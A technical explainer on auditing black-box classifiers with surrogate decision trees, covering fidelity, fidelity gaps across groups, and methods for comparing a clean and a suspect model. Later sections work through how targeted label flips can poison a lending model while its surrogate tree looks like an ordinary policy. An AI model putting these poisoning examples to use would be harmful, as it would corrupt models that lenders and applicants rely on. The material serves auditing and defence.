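Suppose the model ranks income first, then debt, age and postcode, and the tree gives the same ranking with income and debt swapped. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Even if τ is 1, the tree and the model may use the features differently. Age could rank first in both but raise the predicted risk in the tree and lower it in the model. External fidelity is even weaker evidence of which features the model uses. If two features almost always rise and fall together in the test data, a tree can split on either with nearly the same fidelity. The choice may matter little for ordinary inputs, but it matters a great deal if an attacker changes only one of the two features.

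### Measured gaps between groups

Fidelity varies between groups in real data, though often not by much. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured it for groups defined by sex or race. They used four data sets, which covered income, passing the bar exam, death in intensive care and reoffending. For each, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network on half the data, fitted surrogates on another 30%, and used the rest for tuning and testing. They repeated the process five times.

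The table gives their results for sparse decision trees, in percentage points. The shortfall is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the group where it is lowest. The mean gap is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups.

| Prediction | Model | Shortfall of the worst group | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Logistic regression | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| High income | Neural network | 1.1 | 3.4 |
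| Passing the bar exam | Logistic regression | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Passing the bar exam | Neural network | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Neural network | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.9 | 2.3 |

For the bar-exam network, the tree's fidelity for one of five racial groups was 11.5 points below the average. In the other cases, the shortfall for the worst-described group was under 4 points. That group was not always a minority. When there are two groups, the shortfall equals the fidelity gap between them multiplied by the other group's share of the data. For the logistic regression on income, the shortfall was 1.5 points and the gap was 4.5 points, so the sex that the tree described less well made up about two-thirds of the people.

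Balagopalan and colleagues then tried fitting the trees to data with equal numbers from each group. This did not reliably reduce the gaps, and it substantially widened the gap for the intensive-care logistic regression. They also retrained the bar-exam network to treat racial groups more equally. The mean gap in the tree's fidelity fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but by another measure, AUROC, it rose from 5.8 to 7.0. AUROC is the chance that the tree gives a higher score to a random case the model classed as positive than to a random one it classed as negative. An analyst who reported only one measure could mislead readers about whether the retraining had helped.

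They also proved that a surrogate tree misstates the gap in approval rates between two groups by exactly the difference between its average errors in the two groups, counting errors in opposite directions as positive and negative. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, a gap of 10 points, while its tree approves 57% of men and 54% of women, a gap of 3. The tree's approval rate is 3 points too low for men and 4 points too high for women, which accounts for the missing 7 points. If the groups are equally large, this tree could have an overall fidelity of 96.5% and still hide most of the difference in how the model treats men and women.

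The experiments tested groups defined by attributes already recorded in the data sets, such as sex or race, but an attacker can target a much narrower group.

### Surrogate trees for intrusion detectors

Two papers from 2026 report very different fidelity for trees that imitate network intrusion detectors. In *UNAD+*, Alzubi and Stahl (2026) fitted a surrogate tree to a random forest that separates attacks from benign traffic. The tree's fidelity was above 99% on both data sets, CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD. They conclude that the tree captures the forest's main decision rules, and suggest using it to look for blind spots, such as rare attacks that the forest misses.

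The figure supports the conclusion about the main rules much better than the search for blind spots. About 80% of the flows (network connections) in the cleaned CICIDS2017 data are benign, so if the forest's predictions had the same mix, a one-leaf tree that labels every flow benign would score about 80%. A fidelity of 99% also allows 10,000 disagreements in every million flows. The forest trained on only 59 examples of web brute-force attacks, 13 of cross-site scripting, 8 of infiltration and 1 of SQL injection. The tree could misdescribe how the forest handles all four types without visibly changing the overall score. Alzubi and Stahl give one fidelity figure for each data set and no breakdown by attack type.

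Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *IDSForge*, got far worse results when they applied Trustee, the program by Jacobs and colleagues, to a different kind of detector, an autoencoder. This is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild benign traffic and raises an alert when it rebuilds a flow badly. They also tested SCD-Tree, which extracts rules made of feature ranges.

| Data set | Fidelity of Trustee's tree | Fidelity of SCD-Tree's rules |
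|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 50.71% | 94.75% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 59.56% | 93.01% |
| TON-IoT | 46.85% | 92.83% |

With two classes, the best one-leaf tree always has a fidelity of at least 50%. Trustee's tree therefore had lower fidelity than the best one-leaf tree on TON-IoT, and was no more than 0.71 percentage points better on CIC-IDS2017.

These results differ strikingly from those of *UNAD+*, even though CICIDS2017 and CIC-IDS2017 are the same collection of traffic. One likely reason is that a random forest already consists of trees that split on single features, whereas an autoencoder's alert depends on how well it rebuilds many features together. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single tree approximates the autoencoder's boundary too coarsely. The query data may also have contributed, because the surrogates were fitted only on benign flows, while the test included attacks. Neither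 paper therefore shows what fidelity to expect from surrogate trees in general, even on this traffic.

Fu and colleagues use these results to argue against explaining a detector after training it. Even SCD-Tree's rules disagreed with the autoencoder on 5% to 7% of flows, so an operator might see a rule that had nothing to do with the alert. Their own system, IDSForge, makes its decisions with readable rules, so its fidelity is 100% by definition. That is a good argument for building detectors from rules, but it does not help someone who has to examine a black-box model already in use.

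### Equally faithful trees that disagree

Two trees can match a model equally well and still suggest different explanations of it. The simplest case is two trees that always make the same predictions. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, consider a rule that predicts "yes" only if conditions A and B both hold. One tree can test A first and another can test B first, and both will follow the rule exactly.

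The order of the splits still affects Gini importance, a common score that credits each feature with the drop in impurity from its splits. Suppose A and B are each true half the time, independently. Before any split, a quarter of the cases are "yes", so the impurity is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.375. Splitting on A leaves one pure half and one evenly mixed half, with a weighted impurity of 0.25, so A gets credit for 0.125. Splitting the mixed half on B removes the remaining 0.25, so B appears twice as important as A. In the tree that splits on B first, A appears twice as important as B. A measure of internal fidelity based on Gini importance would therefore depend on the arbitrary order of the splits.

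McTavish and colleagues remove the effect of the order in which a tree tests features by converting each tree into a minimal set of logical conditions. They prove that two trees have the same converted form exactly when they make the same predictions. An analyst can therefore convert both trees to check whether a difference in shape reflects a difference in behaviour.

Other trees make different predictions but score about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains all models that score within a chosen margin of the best one. McTavish and colleagues counted the trees in this set for four data sets, allowing at most three levels of questions and a margin of 0.02. Their score combines the error rate with a small penalty for each leaf.

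| Data set | Near-best trees | Trees with different logic |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (accepting a coupon) | 666 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Most near-best trees duplicated the logic of another, but between 55 and 4,657 distinct ones remained, averaged over five subsets of each data set. These trees predicted true labels. The count could differ for surrogates, which predict a model's answers, because those answers are usually less noisy than real outcomes. There is still a choice between different surrogates with similar fidelity, however. Two trees that each have a fidelity of 95% can disagree with each other on up to 10% of inputs, which also makes it harder to compare the trees of two models.

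Other kinds of model have the same problem. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the "Rashomon Quartet", four models of different types that have identical predictive performance but imply entirely different relationships in the data. Making predictions more consistent does not necessarily make explanations more consistent. On software-engineering problems, *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) found that settings which greatly improved agreement between trees' predictions left their structures as varied as before.

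Some of the variation between surrogates comes from the random choice of queries, and more queries can reduce it. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, trained one random forest on simulated data with five features and fitted 100 surrogate trees to it, drawing new queries each time. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs on average. Their structures varied when the limit was 10,000 or 100,000 queries per node, but all 100 trees had the same structure when it was a million. Fidelity hardly changed, so it could not be used to tell whether the structure was stable.

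Their method tests each split before accepting it. It compares the best split with its rivals and estimates the chance that a new set of queries would favour one of them. If that chance is too high, it draws more queries. Let z be the difference in impurity between two splits, divided by the standard error for comparing two separate sets of queries. The required number of queries is roughly

n' = n × (z_target / z)²

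For a 10% risk of choosing the other split, z_target is 1.28. If z is currently 0.4, the method needs about ten times as many queries. Nearly tied splits have a z close to zero and can require a very large number of queries, so in practice the method stops at a preset limit.

Real data can be harder to stabilise. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to answers from 836 people to shorten an 88-question screening test for depression. The resulting tree required at most five questions per person and kept 90% consistency. With up to 500,000 queries per split, the same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. They did not test whether a forest trained on a new sample of patients would produce a different tree.

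An analyst who cannot run that many queries can at least report how uncertain each split is. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) proposes reporting the probability that the algorithm would choose each feature at a node, then the spread of thresholds for the chosen feature. A reader could then see, for example, that the root would almost certainly split on age but that the threshold might be anywhere between 45 and 60.

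An auditor can also examine many good trees together. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list every near-best sparse tree for real data sets. The method in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) finds almost all of them with far less time and memory. The auditor could apply these programs to a model's predictions and check whether a suspicious rule appears in most of the good surrogates or only in a few.

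### Checks by an independent auditor

With so many trees to choose from, whoever fits the surrogate can pick one that makes the model look better than it is. An auditor with query access should therefore fit the tree independently. Choosing the query data, size limit and random seeds before seeing any trees also prevents the auditor from picking a convenient result. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied a different type of explanation, which describes how an input would have to change to get another answer. They found selective reporting very hard to detect afterwards, and recommended reproducible, standardised procedures rather than relying on detection.

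If someone else supplied the tree, the auditor can compare its fidelity across groups and classes. A large gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone chose the tree to mislead, because an imperfect surrogate will almost always fit some groups better than others. Small gaps are reassuring only about the groups the auditor tested.

The auditor can also test individual rules directly on the model. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, call surrogates "usually approximate, low-fidelity explainers" and advise combining them with methods that work on the model itself. In one of their examples, a surrogate tree suggested that a boosted model had learned an interaction between features. They checked this by varying one feature and plotting how the boosted model's predictions changed, both for individual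 cases and on average. The individual curves diverged from the average over the range where the tree showed the interaction, which supported that interpretation.

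## Comparing the trees of a clean and a suspect model

Even a perfectly faithful tree of a poisoned model shows only how the model behaves now. To find out what the poisoning changed, an analyst has to know how the model would have behaved without it. Analysts usually approximate this with a reference model that they trust to be unpoisoned, then explain how the two models differ.

Anyone who can run both models can count their disagreements without fitting any trees. If two loan models give different answers for 3% of applicants, the count is easy to get, but it does not show who those applicants are. A difference region describes some of them by conditions on features, such as "income below 20,000 and more than two earlier loans". Decision trees can find such regions in three ways:

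- Fit a surrogate tree to each model and find the inputs that the two trees classify differently.
- Label each query "same" or "different", depending on whether the models agree on it, and fit one tree to those labels.
- Grow two surrogate trees together, so that they share their upper splits and separate only lower down. Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, call the result a joint surrogate tree.

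All three need the same queries run through both models, and none needs the true labels.

With separate trees, the regions come from comparing each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other. If one leaf predicts "approve", the other predicts "reject", and some applicant could satisfy the conditions of both, the overlap is a difference region. Two trees of depth 6 can have 64 leaves each, giving up to 4,096 pairs. Many of the overlaps are narrow and exist only because the trees split at slightly different thresholds. On a diabetes data set, Haldar and colleagues' tree for a logistic regression first split at a glucose value of 133.5 and their tree for a random forest at 129.5, so everyone between those values took a different branch in each tree.

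### How a joint surrogate tree grows

For the same two diabetes models, the joint tree began with one shared split at 127.5. The algorithm labels every query twice, once with each model's answer, and at each node it calculates three numbers. I₁ is the lowest impurity that any single split can achieve for the first model's labels, and I₂ is the same for the second model's. I₁₂ is the lowest total impurity when both models have to use the same split. Choosing separately can never be worse than sharing, so I₁ + I₂ is at most I₁₂. The trees diverge at the node if

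I₁ + I₂ ≤ α × I₁₂

where the analyst sets α to 1 or less. With α at 1 the condition always holds, and the method produces two separate trees. Lower values keep the trees together for longer. If I₁ is 0.20, I₂ is 0.25 and I₁₂ is 0.50, separate splits would cut the impurity by a tenth, and the trees diverge only if α is at least 0.9.

In most of their experiments, Haldar and colleagues used a simpler rule that favours sharing even more strongly. The trees diverge only when I₁ or I₂ is zero, meaning that at most one split is needed to separate one model's predictions perfectly, and they share no splits after that. Growth stops when the leaves are pure or the tree reaches its height limit, which was 6 in the main tests. If the trees still share every split at that limit, each has its own leaf there, so they can still predict different classes.

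To extract the difference regions, the algorithm goes to each point of divergence and pairs the leaves below it, one from each tree. It keeps the pairs that predict different classes and have overlapping conditions. In a breast cancer example, the trees diverged where one measurement was at least 116.05. Beyond that point the random forest's tree always predicted class 0. The logistic regression's tree predicted class 1 if the same measurement was below 118.85 and a second one was below 0.1. The difference region is therefore

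116.05 ≤ first measurement < 118.85, and second measurement < 0.1

An optional refinement step tries to remove false differences. If a leaf contributes to a difference region and contains queries on which its model gave mixed answers, the algorithm splits that leaf once more and then recalculates the regions. Because it does not split any other leaves, it will usually not find differences that the first pass missed.

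### Results on 13 data sets

Haldar and colleagues trained 11 models on each of 13 data sets. For each data set, they picked the pair of models with the largest gap in accuracy and the pair with the smallest. They scored the difference regions on held-out data using precision and recall. Precision is the share of inputs inside the regions that the two models disagree on. Recall is the share of all the inputs they disagree on that fall inside the regions. The table shows six of the 26 pairs, with averages over five runs.

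| Data and models | Models differ on | Separate trees: precision, recall, rules | Joint tree: precision, recall, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: neural network, boosted trees | 20% | 0.96, 0.88, 70 | 0.96, 0.88, 18 |
| Adult: neural network, decision tree | 8% | 0.45, 0.29, 155 | 0.46, 0.16, 17 |
| Magic: random forest, naive Bayes | 25% | 0.75, 0.58, 363 | 0.75, 0.52, 25 |
| Magic: neural network, decision tree | 11% | 0.43, 0.36, 283 | 0.42, 0.17, 11 |
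| HELOC: boosted trees, random forest | 17% | 0.30, 0.19, 234 | 0.25, 0.06, 15 |
| Waveform: neural network, random forest | 11% | 0.17, 0.32, 725 | 0.10, 0.02, 9 |

Across all 26 pairs, the joint trees needed an average of 21 rules, compared with 337 for the separate trees. Precision was about the same, but the joint trees' recall was 23% lower in relative terms. The separate trees had higher recall for 22 pairs.

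The joint tree is brief partly because it leaves out some differences. On the Adult income data, it found 88% of the differences between one pair of models but only 16% between another pair that differed less often. Its precision also has to be compared with the overall disagreement rate, which is the precision of a method that flags every input. On Waveform, where the models differ on 11% of inputs, the joint tree's precision of 0.10 is no better than picking inputs at random.

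The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can hide this problem. On HELOC, a set of credit records, an older rule-based method got the highest F1 of the five methods tested, for both pairs of models. It did so by flagging practically everything, which gave it a recall of 1.00 but a precision no better than the baseline.

One round of refinement raised the joint tree's precision by 11% on average and cut its recall by 15%, both in relative terms, while the average number of rules rose from 21 to 29. This looks like a poor trade-off for someone investigating poisoning, because false regions are easy to discard. The analyst can draw new inputs inside a region, run both models on them and count the disagreements, but has no comparable check for a difference that no region covers. An analyst looking for a small change may do better with separate trees, using a program to test the hundreds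 of regions and reading only those the test confirms.

Each of these pairs consisted of different types of model trained on the same data, whereas poisoning usually means the same type trained on different data. (Haldar and colleagues also flipped some training labels, in an experiment that the next section covers.) A case study on advertising is closer to poisoning because it compared one model before and after an adjustment, which was meant to correct the model's bias in favour of people who did not own their homes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, changed only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.568. The joint tree showed that, for some non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, the adjusted model predicted a response to the advertisement where the original had not, so the adjustment had increased the favourable predictions for part of a group that was already getting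 too many.

### One tree for the disagreements

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) presents DeltaXplainer, a program that compares two models using a single decision tree. It combines the training data of both models, labels each example by whether the models agree on it, and fits the tree to those labels. Each leaf that predicts disagreement becomes a rule. The user sets only the minimum number of examples per leaf.

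Rida and colleagues tested it on random forests before and after retraining. The retrained forest used all the original training data plus newer data that they had altered by adding random noise to some features, shuffling feature values, or shifting some features by a fixed amount. The results below are for electricity-price data, with at least 1% of the examples in each leaf.

| Alteration | Precision | Recall | Rules |
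|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Shuffled values | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30.3 |
| Fixed shift | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 |

The shift was easiest to describe because it put the disagreements close together. In one of the artificial loan data sets, a single rule captured them with perfect precision and recall. Noise in the same data produced no rules with a minimum leaf size of 1%. The minimum leaf size sets a hard limit on what the method can report, since a change affecting 0.5% of examples can't have its own leaf if every leaf must hold at least 1%.

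Another loan example shows how much the choice of queries matters. One region of the tree contained people with salaries above 170,825 and ages above 129. Rida and colleagues had shifted the ages, salaries and education levels in the newer data, so this region described the altered records. The tree could include it only because those records were among the queries.

A tree of disagreements avoids the copying error that a pair of surrogates introduces, because the analyst knows the correct "same" or "different" label for every query. However, disagreements are usually rare, and a standard tree labels each leaf by majority. Suppose two models differ on 3% of inputs overall but on 40% of those in one leaf. The tree labels that leaf "same", even though it is an excellent lead. When Haldar and colleagues tried a single tree of this kind on the second Magic pair in the table above, its precision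 was 0.58 but its recall was only 0.08. The analyst can avoid part of the problem by reading the disagreement rate in every leaf instead of its label.

Haldar and colleagues object that a tree of disagreements gives no context. When they compared two models on a data set of banknotes, skewness was the second most important feature in both, but the tree of disagreements did not use it. This is a drawback for a reader who wants to understand the models. It matters less to someone looking for tampering, because a feature that both models use in the same way does not help to distinguish them.

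### How copying errors blur the comparison

For methods that compare two surrogates, fidelity limits how much the comparison can establish. Let M₁ and M₂ be the models, T₁ and T₂ their trees, F₁ and F₂ the trees' fidelities, and d(A, B) the share of inputs on which A and B differ. If the trees differ on an input, then either the models differ on it too or at least one tree has copied its model wrongly. Therefore

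d(T₁, T₂) ≤ d(M₁, M₂) + (1 − F₁) + (1 − F₂)

The same argument works with the models and trees exchanged, so

|d(T₁, T₂) − d(M₁, M₂)| ≤ (1 − F₁) + (1 − F₂)

as long as all the rates refer to the same distribution of inputs.

Suppose the models differ on 3% of inputs and each tree has a fidelity of 96%. Each tree then miscopies its model on 4% of inputs, so the trees can differ on anywhere from 0% to 11% of inputs. They differ on 11% if both trees match their models wherever the models differ and make their errors on separate inputs elsewhere, and on 0% if both models get the same tree, which can have 96% fidelity to each of them.

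The trees can differ at the same rate as the models but on the wrong inputs. With two classes, the trees can agree on the whole 3% of inputs where the models differ, which uses 3 points of error, and differ on another 3% where the models agree, which uses 3 more. The total of 6 points is within the 8 available, yet every difference region would be false.

The trees are guaranteed to differ only if their errors add up to less than the models' disagreement rate. If the models disagree on 3% of inputs, the trees' fidelities must average more than 98.5%. The next table applies this bound to the six pairs of models above, using the fidelities that Haldar and colleagues measured for the joint trees. It also gives the approximate share of inputs on which the trees actually differed, calculated as the recall times the models' disagreement rate, divided by the precision.

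| Data and models | Models differ on | Range the bound allows for the joint trees | Joint trees differ on | Separate trees differ on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: neural network, boosted trees | 20% | 17–23% | 18% | 18% |
| Adult: neural network, decision tree | 8% | 0–18% | 3% | 5% |
| Magic: random forest, naive Bayes | 25% | 8–42% | 17% | 19% |
| Magic: neural network, decision tree | 11% | 0–30% | 4% | 9% |
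| HELOC: boosted trees, random forest | 17% | 0–45% | 4% | 11% |
| Waveform: neural network, random forest | 11% | 0–48% | 2% | 21% |

For four of the six pairs, the fidelities are too low to guarantee that the trees differ at all. The joint trees understated the models' disagreement every time, probably because shared splits lead both trees to make the same mistakes. The separate trees could understate or overstate it, and on Waveform they differed almost twice as often as the models did.

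### Why a different root split proves little

The root split is often the most visible difference between two trees, but it is weak evidence. Suppose splitting on income lowers the impurity at the root by 0.120 and splitting on debt lowers it by 0.119. A few changed labels could reverse that order. The new root would then send different queries down each branch, so every later split would be chosen from different data. Zhou and colleagues use this kind of cascade in *Approximation Trees* to illustrate the instability of greedy trees.

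Two surrogate trees can differ even when the model has not changed. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) trained one random forest on breast-screening records and fitted a surrogate tree to it 100 times, each time with 1,000 new queries and a depth limit of 3. They counted two trees as having the same structure if they used the same feature at every split. The most common structure appeared in only 44 of the 100 runs. At least 64 of the trees split first on whether the mass had an irregular shape, and at least 27 split first on the outline of its margin. If an analyst fitted one tree to this forest and another to an exact copy of it, using fresh queries for each, the first splits would differ at least 39% of the time.

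The trees were less stable on a second data set, of measurements from breast tumour cells, where the most common structure appeared in 11 of 100 runs. The remedy applies the test from *Approximation Trees* to whole trees instead of single splits, and adds queries until the chance of getting a different structure is below 5% or the total number of queries reaches 100,000. The most common structure then appeared in 100 of 100 runs on the screening records and 94 of 100 on the cell data. The older split-by-split test did not find a stable structure on the cell data.

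An analyst comparing two models can use the same idea as a control:

1. Draw a new set of queries and run both models on it.
2. Fit a tree to each model's answers.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 100.
4. Compare how the trees vary for one model with how they differ between the models.

If postcode is at the root of 40 of the reference model's trees and 45 of the suspect model's, the difference needs no explanation. If the counts are 2 and 97, the choice of queries does not account for the difference. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* proposes feature and threshold probabilities that suit this comparison. The analyst should also compare the trees' predictions. If two trees fitted to the reference model typically disagree on 6% of inputs, a 7% disagreement between a reference tree and a suspect tree is little evidence that the models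 differ.

More queries remove only the variation that comes from the queries. The copied model would also have been different if it had been trained on another sample, and Zhou and colleagues note that only more training data can reduce that uncertainty. Two clean models can therefore have different trees even when each tree is perfectly stable.

### Keeping successive trees comparable

Another approach is to let the second tree differ from the first only where there is a good reason. Two methods do this when updating ordinary decision trees with new data. To apply them to surrogates, an analyst could start with the reference model's tree and update it with the suspect model's predictions, although neither method has been tested that way.

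Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees*, wanted to spare human reviewers from checking a completely new tree after every update. At each node, their Keep-Regrow algorithm either keeps the old split or grows a new branch, whichever gives the lower score. With the settings they suggest, the score is

errors + 5 × (number of nodes) + 1 × (number of changed nodes)

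If a split changes, everything below it counts as changed too. On six large data sets, with 1,000 training examples in each batch, penalizing changes lowered accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point compared with retraining from scratch. With the penalty set to zero, the algorithm keeps any old branch that does as well as its replacement. This usually made the trees more similar than retraining did, without lowering accuracy.

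Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, measures the change between an old tree and a new one for each input. The path an input takes to its leaf sets a lower and an upper limit on each feature, for example an age between 30 and 50. One version of the measure is the average distance these limits move between the two trees, in standard deviations of each feature. Suzuki's algorithm, CART-BCTX, adds this distance to the usual criterion for choosing splits. It counts only inputs that the old tree classified correctly, which for a surrogate would mean inputs on which the tree matched its model.

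Suzuki ran 100 trials on each of ten data sets, each time building a tree from 500 examples and updating it with 500 more. Ordinary CART substantially changed the explanations of many inputs. CART-BCTX changed them less, and a heavier penalty reduced both the changes and the improvement in accuracy. When the penalty used the distances between limits, the new trees also kept more of the old trees' correct predictions on most of the data sets. A penalty based only on which features appeared in the explanation did this less reliably.

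When a change does appear, these penalties make it more informative to an investigator, because the algorithm accepted it despite them. They also make small changes harder to see. Under Simmons and colleagues' formula, splitting a leaf in two adds two nodes to the total and counts three as changed, for a penalty of 13, so the split must correct more than 13 errors to be worthwhile. If poisoning altered the model's answers on only 10 of 1,000 queries, it could not produce such a split, even if a single condition described those 10 exactly.

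### Finding a reference model

All these comparisons require a clean model, which the analyst often doesn't have. If the developer kept an earlier version of the suspect model, that is the obvious candidate, because it probably has the same design and needs no further training. But if the earlier version was also trained on the poisoned examples, both models may have learned the same behaviour, and it will not appear as a difference between them.

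The other candidate is a new model trained on data that someone has checked. This can remove old poison as well as new if the checks are good enough. But checking is slow, so the clean set may be much smaller than the original, and a model trained on a tenth of the data will make different decisions in many uncertain cases. The new model should at least be the same type as the suspect one and use the same settings. On HELOC, Haldar and colleagues' boosted trees and random forest were trained on the same data and had accuracies of 73.06% and 73.09%, but disagreed on 17% of cases.

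Ordinary retraining also changes a model's answers. In Rida and colleagues' noise test on the electricity data, the forests from before and after retraining disagreed on roughly 5% to 6% of inputs, judging by the scores. Many targeted attacks would change fewer answers than that. Such disagreements are likely to be most common near the boundary between classes, where small changes in the training data can change the predicted class.

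Differences between the models that poisoning didn't cause affect the three methods in distinct ways. With separate trees, they add to the copying errors and create more thin regions. In a single tree of disagreements, they receive the same "different" label as the effects of poisoning, and will determine most of the splits if they are more numerous. A joint tree can absorb many of them into its shared splits, but it may absorb a small effect of poisoning in the same way.

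The analyst needs to measure how much clean models differ from one another. To do this, they can train several reference models on checked data with the original training procedure, changing the random seed and data sample each time. If the suspect model disagrees with every reference model on 60% of inputs in a region, while the reference models disagree with one another on 5%, the region deserves attention. If the reference models disagree with one another on 50%, the region is probably just one where the decision is close.

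This can become a formal test. The analyst trains 19 reference models and scores each of the 20 models, including the suspect, by how strongly its most unusual region departs from the other 19 models. The analyst must search for that region in the same way for every model, because searching only for the suspect's oddities would guarantee finding some. If the suspect is clean and was trained equivalently to the reference models, it has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest score. That figure does not apply to a suspect trained on ten times as much data, which could score highest because of that difference alone.

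An analyst who uses an earlier version for comparison usually has only one copy of it, so cannot measure this spread directly. If the developer kept a series of versions, the differences between past updates show roughly how much change is normal. An unusually large difference would still not prove tampering, because new data or a deliberate correction can also cause one, as happened with the advertising model. An analyst with access to the training examples could next examine those that fall inside the difference region.

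## What flipped training labels do to the surrogate tree

Flipped labels affect a surrogate tree only if they change the model's answers. Whether they do depends more on where the flipped labels are than on how many the attacker flips.

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, each labelled "approved" or "rejected", and trains a model on them.

| Group | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
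| Income under 20,000, no missed payments | 100 | 90 |
| Income under 20,000, missed payments | 100 | 10 |
| Higher income (half with missed payments) | 800 | 720 |

A model that learns the majority decision in each group will reject only low earners with missed payments. A surrogate tree can copy it with two splits, one on income and one on missed payments.

An attacker who flips 10% of all labels at random changes 100 of them. In the first group, about 9 of the 90 approvals become rejections and 1 of the 10 rejections becomes an approval, which leaves about 82 approvals. The majority label stays the same in every group, so the model doesn't change and its surrogate shows no sign of the attack.

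If the attacker instead flips only the 90 approvals in the first group, the model learns to reject everyone who earns under 20,000. This takes fewer flips than the random attack, and the surrogate tree shows the reversal. Even 41 flips would be enough, since they would leave 49 approvals against 51 rejections. The model would give the same answers with 41 flips as with 90, so the tree doesn't show how many labels the attacker changed.

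The poisoned model's tree is also simpler than the clean model's. It has a single split, on income, and its rule looks like an ordinary lending policy. A reader would need a reference model, or knowledge of the lender's real policy, to notice that payment history no longer matters. Fidelity would not reveal the change either, because a tree limited to one split would agree with the clean model on 90% of these applicants and with the poisoned model on 100%.

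A narrower attack makes the tree more complicated. Suppose 20 people in the first group live in one district, and the attacker relabels all their approvals as rejections. If the model learns this exception, the tree needs a third level to isolate those 20 people. A two-level tree would miss them and still have 98% fidelity.

Some models, such as a logistic regression on these features, can't learn such an exception. Logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, so it can't reverse its answer only for people who meet several conditions at once. The flips would shift its whole boundary a little, and the surrogate might then change in places the attacker never touched.

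### Why scattered flips tend to cancel out

If a share p of a group has one of two labels, and the attacker flips each label with probability η, the expected share becomes

p′ = (1 − 2η)p + η

With p = 0.9 and η = 0.1, this gives the 0.82 in the lender example. As long as η is below 0.5, a majority remains a majority on average, even if a smaller one.

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, proved a matching result for the choice of splits. With two classes and a large number of examples at a node, uniform random flips change the drop in Gini impurity from any split to

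(1 − 2η)² × (drop with clean labels)

At a flip rate of 10%, every split therefore keeps 64% of its original value, and at 20% it keeps 36%. The best split is still the best because all of them shrink by the same factor. (Entropy, another common measure of impurity, has no such guarantee, although the counterexample that Ghosh and colleagues give needs a flip rate of 40%.)

The theorem is about trees trained on the flipped labels, not surrogates. It matters here because a black-box model is often a forest of such trees, and if the forest does not change, its surrogate should not change either. The theorem also relies on large nodes. In a small node, the differences between splits shrink while chance variation does not, so nearly tied splits can easily swap ranks.

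Random flips have even less effect when there are more classes. In Khan and Abusager's experiment, each flipped image received a random wrong label out of nine. At the 20% rate, a group of images that all showed the same digit would keep about 80% correct labels, with about 2% for each wrong digit. This helps explain why their random forest lost so little accuracy. Their linear models lost up to 7 percentage points, so at least 7% of the answers changed in the worst case. Ghosh and colleagues note that the usual training objectives for logistic regression and support vector machines are not robust even to uniform flips. A surrogate of one of these models would have some real changes to reproduce.

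Flips in one direction are more dangerous than flips in both. In a group with 55% approvals, flipping 10% of all labels leaves 54% approvals, but flipping 10% of only the approvals leaves 49.5%, so the majority becomes rejections. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites work on spam filters in which relabelling a small fraction of the spam as legitimate mail significantly reduced detection.

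### When the model memorises the flips

Some models fit individual examples instead of the majority around them. For example, k-nearest neighbours classifies an input by a vote among the k most similar training examples. When k is 1, every flipped label changes the answer for inputs close to it, but with a larger k, the correct labels nearby usually outvote the flipped one.

In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier on four data sets for detecting malicious software and network attacks, with 5% to 25% of the labels flipped at random. The table shows the accuracy of k-nearest neighbours with clean labels and with 25% of labels flipped.

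| Data set | k = 3, clean | k = 3, 25% flipped | k = 15, clean | k = 15, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotDroid | 97.5% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| CTU-13 | 97.8% | 72.0% | 96.6% | 87.5% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 81.6% | 64.5% | 80.7% | 74.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 99.6% | 73.5% | 99.4% | 90.4% |

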